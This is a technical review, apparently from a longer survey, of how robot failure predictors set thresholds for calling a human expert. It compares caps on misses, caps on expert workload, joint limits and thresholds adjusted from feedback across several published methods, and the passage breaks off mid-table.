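A simulator can detect a collision, but some kinds of danger need a human judge. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch recordings of a robot and stop each one when it looked unsafe. Their program saves the robot's state at that moment. It gives a new state a high danger score if that state is close to one of the saved states and far from the states in safe runs.

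Normally the developer would have to hold some failures back to set the threshold. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with this score, the developer can use the same failures to compute the score and set the threshold, which helps when there are only a few dozen. The developer sets the threshold using the distance from each stopped state to its nearest neighbour among the others.

The guarantee also holds for whole runs, so on average at most a share *a* of the runs that the expert would have stopped will pass without an alert. This follows from the guarantee for single states, because a run with no alert has none at its last state. But an alert counts as a success even if it comes at the moment the expert would have pressed stop, so the expert may have no time to react. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the expert stop runs early, or that the program mark a state from several steps before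 the failure.

They also show how a developer might choose the cap. If a share β of runs becomes unsafe, the share that becomes unsafe without warning is at most *a* × β. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of its runs and its developer will accept failures without warning in 1% of runs. The developer can then cap the miss rate at 10%, which takes nine recorded failures. A robot that seldom fails can therefore have a higher cap, which takes far fewer recorded failures.

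In one simulated test, a quadcopter flew towards a goal past obstacles that were not included in its planning program, and it crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded failures and a 20% cap on the miss rate, the warning system prevented every collision in 50 new flights. In another test, a neural network steered a simulated quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One of the authors watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The warning system learned from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, and its average miss rate over 20 random splits stayed below the cap.

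The false-alarm rate had no such guarantee and depended on the score. A score that used only the distance to safe states did poorly because it rated safe flights from unfamiliar starting points as dangerous. For the camera images, a simple statistical compression learned from the safe flights gave fewer false alarms than a large pretrained image model. All these versions kept to the same cap on misses, so a worse score meant more false alarms for the person answering the alerts.

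### When one particular predictor breaks the cap

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) object in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* that a conformal guarantee holds only on average over the failures that the developer might have recorded. A developer who happens to record unusually blatant failures will set the threshold too high, and that predictor will miss more failures than the cap allows for as long as it is in use. The average miss rate stays within the cap because other developers will set their thresholds too low.

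If there are 19 independent recorded failures and the threshold is set at the lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds 5% whenever all 19 come from the 95% of failures with higher scores. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, so more than a third of developers who follow the recipe exactly would end up with a predictor that exceeds the 5% cap.

Luo and colleagues had looked at this variation in one of their driving tests and found it reassuring. With the cap set at 6%, the variance of the miss rate across 100 splits was 0.0014, or a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. That is large relative to the cap, although some of it must come from the small number of dangerous examples in each test set.

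Farid and colleagues want a guarantee that holds with high probability for the predictor that the developer actually has. They use PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Training produces a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network. The bound on the expected error is the error on the training environments plus a penalty,

√[(*D* + ln(2√*N* / δ)) / 2*N*],

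where *N* is the number of environments, *D* measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. The training procedure minimises the whole sum, so it favours predictors whose accuracy it can certify.

A bound on total error isn't enough when failures are rare. In a small worked example, Farid and colleagues show that if at least 87.5% of cases are successes, the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure. They therefore derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms, and developers can choose how to weight the two in training. Unlike the conformal threshold, this method limits both error rates.

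It needs far more data, though. For a drone that had to avoid obstacles, Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to find a starting distribution and another 10,000 to compute the bound. With *N* = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the penalty is at least 2.2 percentage points. The bound on the miss rate divides this penalty by the share of environments that end in failure. If one in ten ends in failure, the penalty is at least 22 points, which makes a 5% cap impossible to certify.

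The drone failed in 25% of ordinary test environments and 51% of those with hidden obstacles, often enough for the bounds to be useful. The bounds on total error were 12.8% and 15.4%, and the error rates in simulation were 10.1% and 12.5%. On a real drone, the predictor missed none of the 11 failures in 30 flights and raised three false alarms. On a real robot arm picking up mugs, it raised three false alarms and missed one failure in one group of 30 attempts. This was slightly more errors than the bound allowed, perhaps because real camera images differ from simulated ones.

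Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate would be a problem for any statistical method, since ten thousand runs would contain about ten failures. Even the 19 failures required for the conformal threshold would take around 19,000 runs to collect.

A simpler answer to their objection is to use a high-confidence version of conformal prediction. They wrote that this was computationally intractable except in very simple settings, and a single threshold on a single score is such a setting. If the developer records 59 independent failures instead of 19 and keeps the threshold at the lowest score, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% falls from 38% to 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a 1% cap, the same confidence requires 299 failures instead of 99. The extra protection requires about three times as many recorded failures. It also leads to more queries, because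 the lowest of 59 scores is usually lower than the lowest of 19.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this high-confidence form in KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written instructions. The difficulty is often an ambiguous instruction. If someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one.

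In KnowNo, a large language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo discards every option whose probability is below a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to a human, who picks one or halts it.

To set the threshold, a person labels the correct option in a few hundred example scenarios, and the program records the probability the model assigned to that option in each. The threshold must be low enough to keep the correct option in the desired share of new scenarios. For a task with several steps, the program uses the correct option's lowest probability across all steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

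Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took one and a half hours to label for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step ones. To be 99% confident that the program would fail at most 15% of the time, given the particular examples they had, they had to set its target failure rate to about 11%.

KnowNo guarantees that the robot, with human help, completes at least a chosen share of its tasks. This caps failures as a share of all tasks, whereas the miss rate counts them only as a share of the tasks where the robot would have gone wrong alone. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The robot's plan was right 62% of the time when it always followed the model's first choice, and 87% of the time with KnowNo. The remaining 13% is within the 15% that the target allows, but it could amount to about a third of the 38% that the robot would have got wrong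 alone.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of its tasks.

KnowNo asked for help in 67% of the kitchen scenarios. A simpler method that added up the model's probabilities without calibration needed help in 81% to reach the same plan success. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, an older language model that tended to favour the last two options listed. Plan success stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%. In a separate multi-step task, in which a robot arm sorted toy food, KnowNo met a 75% target for plan success but needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

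These help rates matter because KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the human always answers correctly, an assumption that Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. If the human answered one query in ten wrongly, a 67% help rate could add nearly seven percentage points of failures that the calibration doesn't cover.

### Recorded successes cap false alarms instead

Most recent failure detectors for robot arms also use conformal prediction, but many use it to cap false alarms rather than misses. The derivation works for any group of recorded cases, but it limits the error rate only for that group. If the developer records successful attempts and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of them exceed it, then at most 5% of future successes will trigger an alarm. This threshold does not limit the miss rate. If the scores were random numbers, the detector would miss 95% of failures, the reverse of the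 result in the grasping test.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successes because, they argue, a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. In a task as simple as putting a square on a peg, their robot dropped the square early or late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted in several directions. Successful examples are plentiful because people provide them when they train the robot. FAIL-Detect learns what successful attempts look like, scores how much the current one differs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold changes during the attempt because a score that is normal while the arm is lifting may signal failure while it is reaching.

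This argument has some force against caps on misses. A cap based on 19 recorded failures applies only to future failures of the same kinds, in the same proportions, so it doesn't cover a kind that nobody has recorded. But a detector that learns only from successes provides no figure for misses, and it relies on new kinds of failure looking unusual.

Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. At 76%, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 48%. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the detector would miss 43% of failures. These averages use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so a developer who must choose one method in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

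The cap on false alarms did not always hold either. When Xu and colleagues tested real robots with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour but kept the old threshold, some versions of the detector flagged nearly every successful attempt. They note that the robots were often slow or jerky in these tests even when they succeeded, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

Several related detectors make the same choice. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) guarantees a limit on the probability of flagging a successful attempt. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) sets its threshold from expert demonstrations alone, then uses a vision-language model to dismiss anomalies that look harmless. This second stage should reduce false alarms further, but each real failure the model dismisses is another miss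 that the conformal calculation doesn't count.

*SAFE* trains its score on both failed and successful attempts, which should help it tell them apart, even on tasks it hasn't seen. But only the cases used to set the threshold can cap the miss rate, not the training data. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on *SAFE*, describes α, the setting that controls the threshold, as a way to express how much risk an operator will tolerate. Under FAIL-Detect's calibration, α is the allowed false-alarm rate, so an operator who lowered it from 10% to 1% to be cautious would raise the threshold and let more failures through.

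A developer with records of both kinds can compute two thresholds, the highest that caps misses and the lowest that caps false alarms. If the first is lower than the second, no single threshold satisfies both caps. In Luo and colleagues' grasping test, no threshold kept both error rates at or below 5%. The setting that missed 5% of failures had an 11% false-alarm rate, and the setting that reduced false alarms to 4% missed 10% of failures.

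## Capping the expert's workload and accepting the remaining misses

An expert who supervises a group of warehouse robots has perhaps eight hours in a shift, and a more sensitive failure predictor doesn't add to that time. If the robots send more queries than the expert can handle, some queries wait and others get a hasty answer, and nobody has decided which. Supporters of a workload cap prefer to make that decision in advance. They limit the queries to a number the expert can handle, use them when the agent is most likely to fail, and accept the misses that remain.

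Missed failures are easier to accept when they result in a dropped ring or a badly folded cloth, as in most of the experiments below. Gao and colleagues warn that although fewer interventions may save money, withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

### Calling the expert when the agent would act differently

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) aims to reduce the labelling that DAgger requires, which Zhang and Cho say easily exhausts a human. Their algorithm, SafeDAgger, adds a classifier to a neural network that steers a car. The classifier predicts, without asking the expert, whether the network's steering angle would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only these moments go into the new training data. Otherwise the network drives.

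Zhang and Cho set the amount so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. They tested the system in a racing simulator, on three tracks it had not trained on. A network trained only on recorded driving did badly alone but drove perfectly with the classifier, which gave the expert control for 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the network drove perfectly by itself.

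SafeDAgger reduces queries to the expert but doesn't cap them. It treats disagreement with the expert as a sign of danger, but its measure of disagreement left out braking, so a network that steered like the expert and failed to brake would have counted as safe.

The expert in these tests was also a program, with full access to the simulator's state. The simulator ran at 30 steps per second, and a program can take the wheel for one step and then give it back. An expert that drove 7% of the time could have made a few long takeovers or hundreds of very short ones, and a human driver could manage only the long ones.

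### Fewer and longer takeovers

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, therefore counted the cost of switching. They define the expert's burden as

burden = *L* × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions),

where *L* is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover involves two switches, one at the start and one at the end. If *L* is 5, ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 units of time, while two takeovers of ten actions cost 4 × 5 + 20 = 40. The expert performs 20 actions either way.

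LazyDAgger calls the expert by the same rule as SafeDAgger but uses a stricter rule for handing control back. While the expert is in control, the program can compare the expert's actual action with the one the agent would have taken, so it doesn't need the classifier's prediction. It returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 uses a similar gap to keep the boiler from switching on and off every minute.

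On three simulated walking robots, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Whether that reduced the total burden depended on *L*. For the robot with the 46% reduction, LazyDAgger's takeovers were longer, so the total burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

A physical test had a robot smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a human on call. Each method had ten attempts.

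| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | 53 | 21 |
| Expert actions | 34 | 43 |
| Failures because the robot did not call | 3 | 2 |

SafeDAgger's other five failures happened because it took control back from the expert too early and ran out of moves. LazyDAgger eliminated these, but both of its failures were misses, where the predictor didn't call the expert. Longer takeovers make each call more useful, but they don't prevent misses.

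### Turning a target rate into thresholds

With SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the developer chooses a threshold and finds out afterwards how often the robot calls for help. With *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the user instead specifies the share of steps at which the robot should call for help, and the program works out the thresholds.

ThriftyDAgger gives each situation two scores. The novelty score is the disagreement among five copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. Another network, trained on past attempts, estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task, and the risk score is one minus that estimate. The risk score is needed because some delicate moments, such as lowering a ring over a peg, are familiar and so score low on novelty.

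For a target of 1%, the program sets each threshold at the score exceeded in only 1% of the situations the robot has visited. It recalculates the thresholds after every episode, which partly addresses Cai, Peng and Zhou's criticism of fixed thresholds. The expert keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the expert's and the risk score is below its median.

Either score can trigger a call, so a 1% target for each allows a combined rate of up to 2%. In a simulated task with a ring and a peg, Hoque and colleagues report switching rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, which they describe as approximately within the budget. They also count 84 takeovers in 10,000 training steps, which is 0.8% of all steps but 1.4% of the 5,847 steps the robot took itself.

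The expert took the other 4,153 steps, so with a target of 1%, the expert operated the robot for 42% of the training. Under HG-DAgger, where the human decides when to step in, the expert operated it for 17%. Hoque and colleagues argue that the number of calls is the right thing to limit when switching is the greatest burden. This seems right for someone who has to walk across a warehouse to reach the robot, but less so for someone already sitting at the controls.

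After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed the task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger had collected more than twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger, so better timing of interventions may not explain the whole difference between them. With an expert on call, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded in all 20 attempts, but a system that fails one time in eight would also do so about 7% of the time.

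### Ten people, three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues also tested how these interruptions affect a person with other work to do. They recruited seven men and three women aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics or AI. Each participant supervised three simulated robots putting rings on pegs, and tried all four algorithms in random order.

Between calls, the participants played Concentration, a game in which players turn over face-down cards to find matching pairs. When a chime sounded, they stopped playing, helped the robots in the order in which they had called, and then went back to the cards. Under HG-DAgger they had no card game, because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. Each session lasted 350 steps, or between ten and thirteen minutes. These are the averages:

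| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Rings placed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Robots' mean idle time, in steps | not reported | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Seconds spent operating robots | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots placed 80% more rings than with the next best method, and the participants found 58% more pairs. In a questionnaire, participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once with HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger frustrated them because it kept asking for help in very similar situations and they made little progress in the game.

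This is good evidence that fewer and better-timed calls leave people more able to do something else. The sessions were too short to show fatigue over a working day, and nobody measured whether participants overlooked dangers. Robots that called for help also stood still until their turn came, which would be much more dangerous for a car on a motorway.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, the participants spent 179 of the 350 steps operating a robot. If three robots take up about half of a person's time, six would take up all of it, and a queue would build up well before that. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) is about sharing a few humans among many robots. In a large fleet, the cap is the number of people on shift. When more robots need help than there are people free, the system has to rank the robots, because a threshold alone can't determine which one to help first.

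### A fixed number of corrections per round

A score that depends on the robot's current policy may need retraining or recalibration whenever the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by scoring task progress instead. It uses Robometer-4B, a general-purpose model that estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 from camera images and a written instruction.

Their program calls the expert in either of two cases:

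- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost steadily and is now at least 0.05 below its highest point in that period. This can happen when the robot drops something.
- Over the last 225 steps, progress has shown no upward trend. This can happen when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

To measure the trend, the program ranks the progress estimates and correlates the ranks with time. It calls the expert when the correlation is below −0.9 in the short window or below 0 in the long one. The settings stay the same as the policy learns.

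The cap applies to each round of training. In simulation, there were three rounds, and each ended when the expert had supplied 3,000 successful corrections. Once called, the expert finished the attempt. The cap limits the expert's total work but not how quickly the calls come. One advantage over a cap on the rate of calls is that data collection stops when the cap is reached, so the robot doesn't carry on with nobody to call.

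Li and colleagues compared Reward-DAgger with five other methods: ThriftyDAgger, a version of *SAFE*, a novelty score from Xu and colleagues' work on FAIL-Detect, and Diff-DAgger and UCF, which both measure the policy's own uncertainty. At its most accurate setting, Reward-DAgger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96% on each of four simulated tasks, higher than any of the others. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate therefore added up to 8% at most. The expert in simulation was another robot policy. After the three rounds, the robot trained with Reward-DAgger had the highest success rate on two tasks and was competitive on the other two.

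Li and colleagues compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger on a real robot arm with a human expert. The table gives the robot's success rate without help over 20 attempts, so a difference of five percentage points is a single attempt.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger, two rounds | ThriftyDAgger, two rounds | Diff-DAgger, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
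| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

They also report a "return on human effort", which is the success rate of the robot and expert together, divided by one plus the share of attempts in which the expert steps in. A robot that always calls an expert who always succeeds gets 0.5, the same as a robot that never calls and fails half the time. The measure is therefore a poor guide where failures do serious harm.

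Each task had only 20 attempts, so the published scores can be converted back to counts. The totals for the four tasks after two rounds of training are as follows.

| | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the robot failed when left alone | 29 | 38 |
| No call, or a call too late to help | 2 (7%) | 8 (21%) |
| Attempts the robot completed when left alone | 51 | 42 |
| Unnecessary calls | 10 to 12 (20–24%) | 26 to 32 (62–76%) |

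Reward-DAgger did better on both counts, although about one in five successful attempts still triggered a call. The figures come from different policies, since each method had trained its own. Nobody took over during these tests, so the figures also depend on an annotator's judgment of whether an expert could still have rescued each attempt.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reacts only after something has started to go wrong. The robot may keep missing a grasp for several seconds before the long window shows a plateau. They say this limits the method's use where the risk is high or a failure is hard to undo.

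### What a budget can't cover

Suppose an expert can answer 100 queries in every 5,000 steps, and each query covers one step. If 25 of the steps are dangerous, the expert can check them all even if the other 75 queries go to safe steps. If 200 are dangerous, the expert will miss at least 100 of them, however good the predictor is.

| Dangerous steps | Misses if every query concerns danger, where possible | Misses if one query in four does |
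|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 (75%) |
| 200 | 100 (50%) | 175 (88%) |

With *B* queries that each cover one step and *D* dangerous steps, the miss rate is at least 1 − *B*/*D* whenever *D* is larger than *B*. Longer takeovers can reduce misses. If each of 100 queries hands the expert ten steps, they could cover up to 1,000 dangerous steps, but they also take ten times as much of the expert's time.

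Dangerous steps tend to become more common after a change for the worse, such as a worn gripper or a bad software update. Thresholds like ThriftyDAgger's depend only on how a situation ranks among past ones. If every situation became riskier, the robot would call the expert more often at first. As the new situations accumulated in its records, the thresholds would rise and the calls would fall back towards the target, even though the danger remained. A developer who watches for the temporary increase would at least get a warning.

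A workload cap can also hide a worthless predictor. If the scores were random, the robot would still call the expert 100 times in 5,000 steps, but it would catch just 2% of the dangerous steps. The expert may not notice the problem because the number of calls would look normal. A cap on misses would expose such a predictor because the robot would have to call far more often.

Under a daily cap, the implied value of preventing a miss also changes from day to day. On a quiet Monday, the hundredth-riskiest step might have one chance in 1,000 of ending badly, and the robot still calls the expert. On a bad Tuesday, the robot might use up its 100 calls and go ahead with a step that has one chance in three. The developer has therefore treated preventing a miss as worth at least 1,000 queries on Monday and at most three on Tuesday. Apart from the expert's workload, it's hard to think of a reason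 to value the same accident so differently.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the target could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. That would mean more misses unless the robots also do less work or easier work at night. Where standing still is safe, the robots could instead stop once the budget runs out, which would turn the misses into delays.

### Limiting errors and calls together

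Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, try to cap both quantities. Their system, RCIP, is for robots that have to guess what a person wants. In one example, a person sorts objects into bins for vegetables, toys and orange things, and the robot must decide where to put a carrot.

Like KnowNo, RCIP keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. Here the options are the person's possible intentions, and the robot asks only if the intentions it keeps lead to different actions. For example, it doesn't ask whether the person means "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin.

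The developer sets one limit on errors and another on how often the robot asks for help. An error is a case where the right action isn't among those the program keeps. RCIP then uses recorded examples to test many combinations of a threshold and a "temperature", a number that makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme. In their experiments, Lidard and colleagues used 2,000 thresholds, five temperatures and 400 examples.

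For each setting, the program takes these steps:

1. Measure the error rate and the help rate on the examples.
2. For each limit, calculate a bound on how likely a result this good would be if the true rate were above the limit.
3. Accept the setting only if the larger of the two bounds is small enough.

A few of the 10,000 settings could pass by luck, so the program tests them in a planned order and uses a stricter standard to account for this. For single decisions, this guarantees with 99% confidence that all accepted settings stay within both limits.

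The guarantee on help is weaker for a series of decisions. One wrong action can lead to situations unlike the recorded ones, where the robot may ask more often, so the guaranteed limit on help is the calibrated limit plus the error limit. To guarantee help in at most 40% of tasks with an error limit of 15%, the developer has to calibrate for a help rate of 25%.

In a simulated test, a robot car had to work out which of five narrow hallways a human driver would use. With the error limit at 15%, RCIP's plans succeeded 86% of the time, and it asked for help in 27% of cases. KnowNo, which adjusts only the threshold, succeeded 87% of the time but asked for help in 58% of cases. The difference was smaller on real robots. RCIP asked for help in 87% of the tasks in one sorting experiment and 85% in another, compared with 98% and 93% for KnowNo. The RCIP paper's introduction gives the overall reduction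 in help as 5–30% and its conclusion gives 8–87%, so the individual experiments are a better guide.

If the limits are too tight, no setting meets both. Lidard and colleagues show that in the hallway test, the number of acceptable settings shrinks to zero as both limits fall. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, neither threshold met both the 5% cap on misses and the budget of 250 queries.

If the result is empty, the developer learns before the robot starts work that the available expert time hasn't been shown to be enough for the safety they want. With a workload cap alone, they would have got a threshold anyway and discovered the misses later. The two limits may still be compatible, because with only 400 examples, a setting with a true error rate of 14% would usually fail a test against a 15% limit. More examples might therefore be enough to show that a setting meets both limits.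 Otherwise the developer has to find more expert time, accept more errors, give the robot an easier job or improve the predictor. In the hallway test, a better predictor cut RCIP's requests for help from 27% to 4% with about the same success rate, and with an even better one, RCIP needed no help and made no errors.

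## Letting the expert's reactions set the threshold

A cap on misses or queries requires the developer to choose a number before the robot starts work, and the right number varies. A robot that stacks glasses needs closer supervision than one that stacks towels. A robot that failed half its attempts last month may now fail one in twenty. Supervisors may also differ in whether they can tolerate a query every few minutes.

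The fourth view is that nobody needs to work out the threshold in advance, because the expert's behaviour reflects everything it depends on. Experts accept an alarm when they agree that the agent needed help. If they dismiss one, the predictor is too sensitive for that task, agent and expert, and if they step in before any alarm, it isn't sensitive enough. Ablett and colleagues designed FIRE on this principle, so the expert never has to choose a threshold.

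### A threshold learned from takeovers

Kelly and colleagues had used part of this idea in 2018 in HG-DAgger, an algorithm in which the human driver decides when to take over. Its driving policy is a group of neural networks, and the program measures doubt by how widely their commands differ. An earlier algorithm, EnsembleDAgger, handed control to the expert when doubt was high, but it included no method for choosing the threshold.

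HG-DAgger records the doubt each time the driver takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, so after 40 takeovers it is the average of the last ten. Earlier takeovers are excluded because they happened under policies much worse than the final one. A nervous driver who takes over early, while doubt is still low, will produce a lower threshold than a relaxed driver.

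To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the trained car at simulated points where doubt was either below or above the threshold. They drew both groups from the same limited range of positions, angles and speeds so that the high-doubt group would not consist of hopeless cases.

| | Started below the threshold | Started above it |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Road departures per kilometre | 0.6 | 12.1 |
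| Average length of a departure | 1.6 s | 3.7 s |

They also mapped the doubt around the car for 40 random arrangements of obstacles. The learned threshold was close to the best possible for separating free road from everything else. In one map, a slightly higher threshold classified dangerous areas as safe.

So a driver's takeovers do contain information about where the danger lies. But Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to evaluate the finished policy, never to call the driver, and it would have been a poor alarm. The threshold is an average, so about half of the takeovers used to calculate it probably happened at lower doubt. An alarm set there would not have gone off many of the times when the driver thought it necessary to step in. The driver also had no alarms to dismiss, so they couldn't show that a threshold was too sensitive.

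### How FIRE adjusts itself

FIRE uses all three reactions. Its score comes from a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Given a situation and an action, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the pair resembles the expert's behaviour. If the agent acted exactly as the expert would, even a perfect discriminator couldn't distinguish the two and would output 0.5. A lower output suggests that the agent is doing something the expert wouldn't do.

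Real discriminators make mistakes, so FIRE raises an alarm only after β consecutive outputs below 0.5. The 0.5 cutoff is fixed, and β is adjusted instead. A larger β makes the predictor less sensitive.

FIRE then changes β according to the expert's reaction.

| The expert's reaction | How FIRE counts it | Change in β |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the agent would fail, and takes over | Correct alarm | None |
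| Disagrees, and lets the agent continue | False alarm | +1 |
| Stops the agent before any alarm | Miss | −3 |

β starts at 20. Suppose the expert dismisses two alarms, then has to stop the robot without an alarm, then dismisses another. β goes to 21, 22, 19 and back to 20. A late alarm counts as a miss if the expert steps in first.

Ablett and colleagues chose steps of 3 and 1 because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. A miss makes the agent fail or forces the expert to react quickly, whereas a false alarm only requires the expert to let the agent continue, with no need to hurry. They suggest that experts with other preferences use a larger step for whichever error they tolerate less.

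### Where the rule settles

The FIRE paper doesn't work out where β ends up, but a short calculation gives a good idea. Suppose that over 100 episodes there are *F* false alarms and *M* misses, and the expert reports every miss. Then

change in β = *F* − 3*M*.

If *F* is more than three times *M*, β rises, which makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. If *F* is less than three times *M*, β falls. β stops drifting when *F* = 3*M*, so the rule settles at about three false alarms per miss.

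This rule fixes the ratio of false alarms to misses, but not how many of each occur. Three false alarms and one miss per hundred episodes satisfy it, and so do 30 false alarms and ten misses. The number of errors depends on how well the discriminator separates good attempts from bad ones. With a poor discriminator, the expert might have to rescue the robot ten times in every hundred attempts, and β would stay where it was because 30 false alarms balanced the ten misses. The expert can show displeasure with each error, but the rule cannot register that there are too many errors of both kinds.

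The ratio can also lead to far more misses than the developer expects. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 50 dangerous ones, the high threshold gave 199 false alarms and ten misses. Under FIRE's rule, those errors would raise the equivalent of β by 199 and lower it by 30. The predictor would therefore become less sensitive and settle at a threshold where it missed more than ten of the 50 dangerous actions. Keeping it at the high threshold would require subtracting about 20 for each miss instead of 3, and keeping it at the low threshold would require subtracting 995.

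Setting the steps to match how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm also doesn't reliably give the best threshold. That threshold depends on how many *extra* false alarms it takes to avoid one more miss, whereas FIRE balances total false alarms against total misses. In the example, the low threshold was better than the high one if a miss was worse than about 225 queries, but a step of 225 for each miss would not be enough to keep the rule at the low threshold.

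The balance also changes as the agent improves. The table assumes at most one error per episode and a predictor that misses 10% of the episodes that would fail.

| Episodes in 100 that would fail | Misses | False alarms at which β is steady | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 30% |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

When failures are rare, the predictor can keep its miss rate at 10% only if it hardly ever raises a false alarm. Most predictors can't, so β rises and the miss rate rises with it, even though the number of misses may fall. Ablett and colleagues similarly write that β becomes less useful as it approaches the length of an episode, and that it should get there only once the agent succeeds almost every time. An expert who dismissed most alarms from a nearly perfect robot would probably want β to be that high, but one who worried about the robot's one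 remaining way to fail might not.

All of this assumes the expert judges each alarm correctly. If the expert wrongly dismisses a real warning, the agent continues and β rises by 1, so the next warning of that kind will come later. If the expert then notices the mistake and stops the robot, β falls by 3. If the expert never notices, the system records an end-to-end miss as a false alarm and becomes less sensitive. FIRE also depends on the expert to report misses, which can't happen when nobody is watching.

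The published algorithm also has a smaller problem. After the expert dismisses an alarm at β = 20, the next alarm requires 21 low outputs in a row, and the next step can supply the 21st. Implemented as written, the algorithm could stop the robot and ask the expert again at every step until the discriminator's output recovered. Any practical version would presumably wait a while after a dismissal, because otherwise one harmless but unusual movement could raise β several times.

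### Three tasks and a slow alarm

Ablett and colleagues tested FIRE with a human expert and a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push one block close to another, put a cylinder on a coaster, or pick up a long block lying at any angle and put it on a plate. In the last task, the expert corrected the arm with a virtual-reality hand tracker.

The expert first gave 15 or 50 demonstrations, depending on the task. After at most 50 minutes of running time, the agent succeeded in over 80% of its attempts at each task. Behavioural cloning with the same number of expert examples did worse, and extra demonstrations did not reliably improve it. A method for inferring the expert's goals and training the agent to pursue them needed at least ten times as much experience.

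These results support correcting the agent when it gets into trouble. They provide much less evidence about the adjustable threshold, because the experiments included no version with a fixed β. The success rates also don't show how many alarms the expert had to answer before the agent reached them.

The discriminator's predictions were better than chance in most cases, though the margin varied by task. They did not consistently improve with more data. Disagreement among ten copies of the policy, the kind of score HG-DAgger used, did better than the discriminator in some cases and worse in others. Sounding the alarm when either method predicted failure generally gave at least reasonable results.

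Waiting for β low outputs delays the alarm. Ablett and colleagues used the average outputs in successful and failed attempts to estimate how large β had to be to predict failures correctly more often than not. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the delays are as follows.

| Task | β | Steps in an attempt | Minimum delay | Last step at which low outputs can begin and still raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
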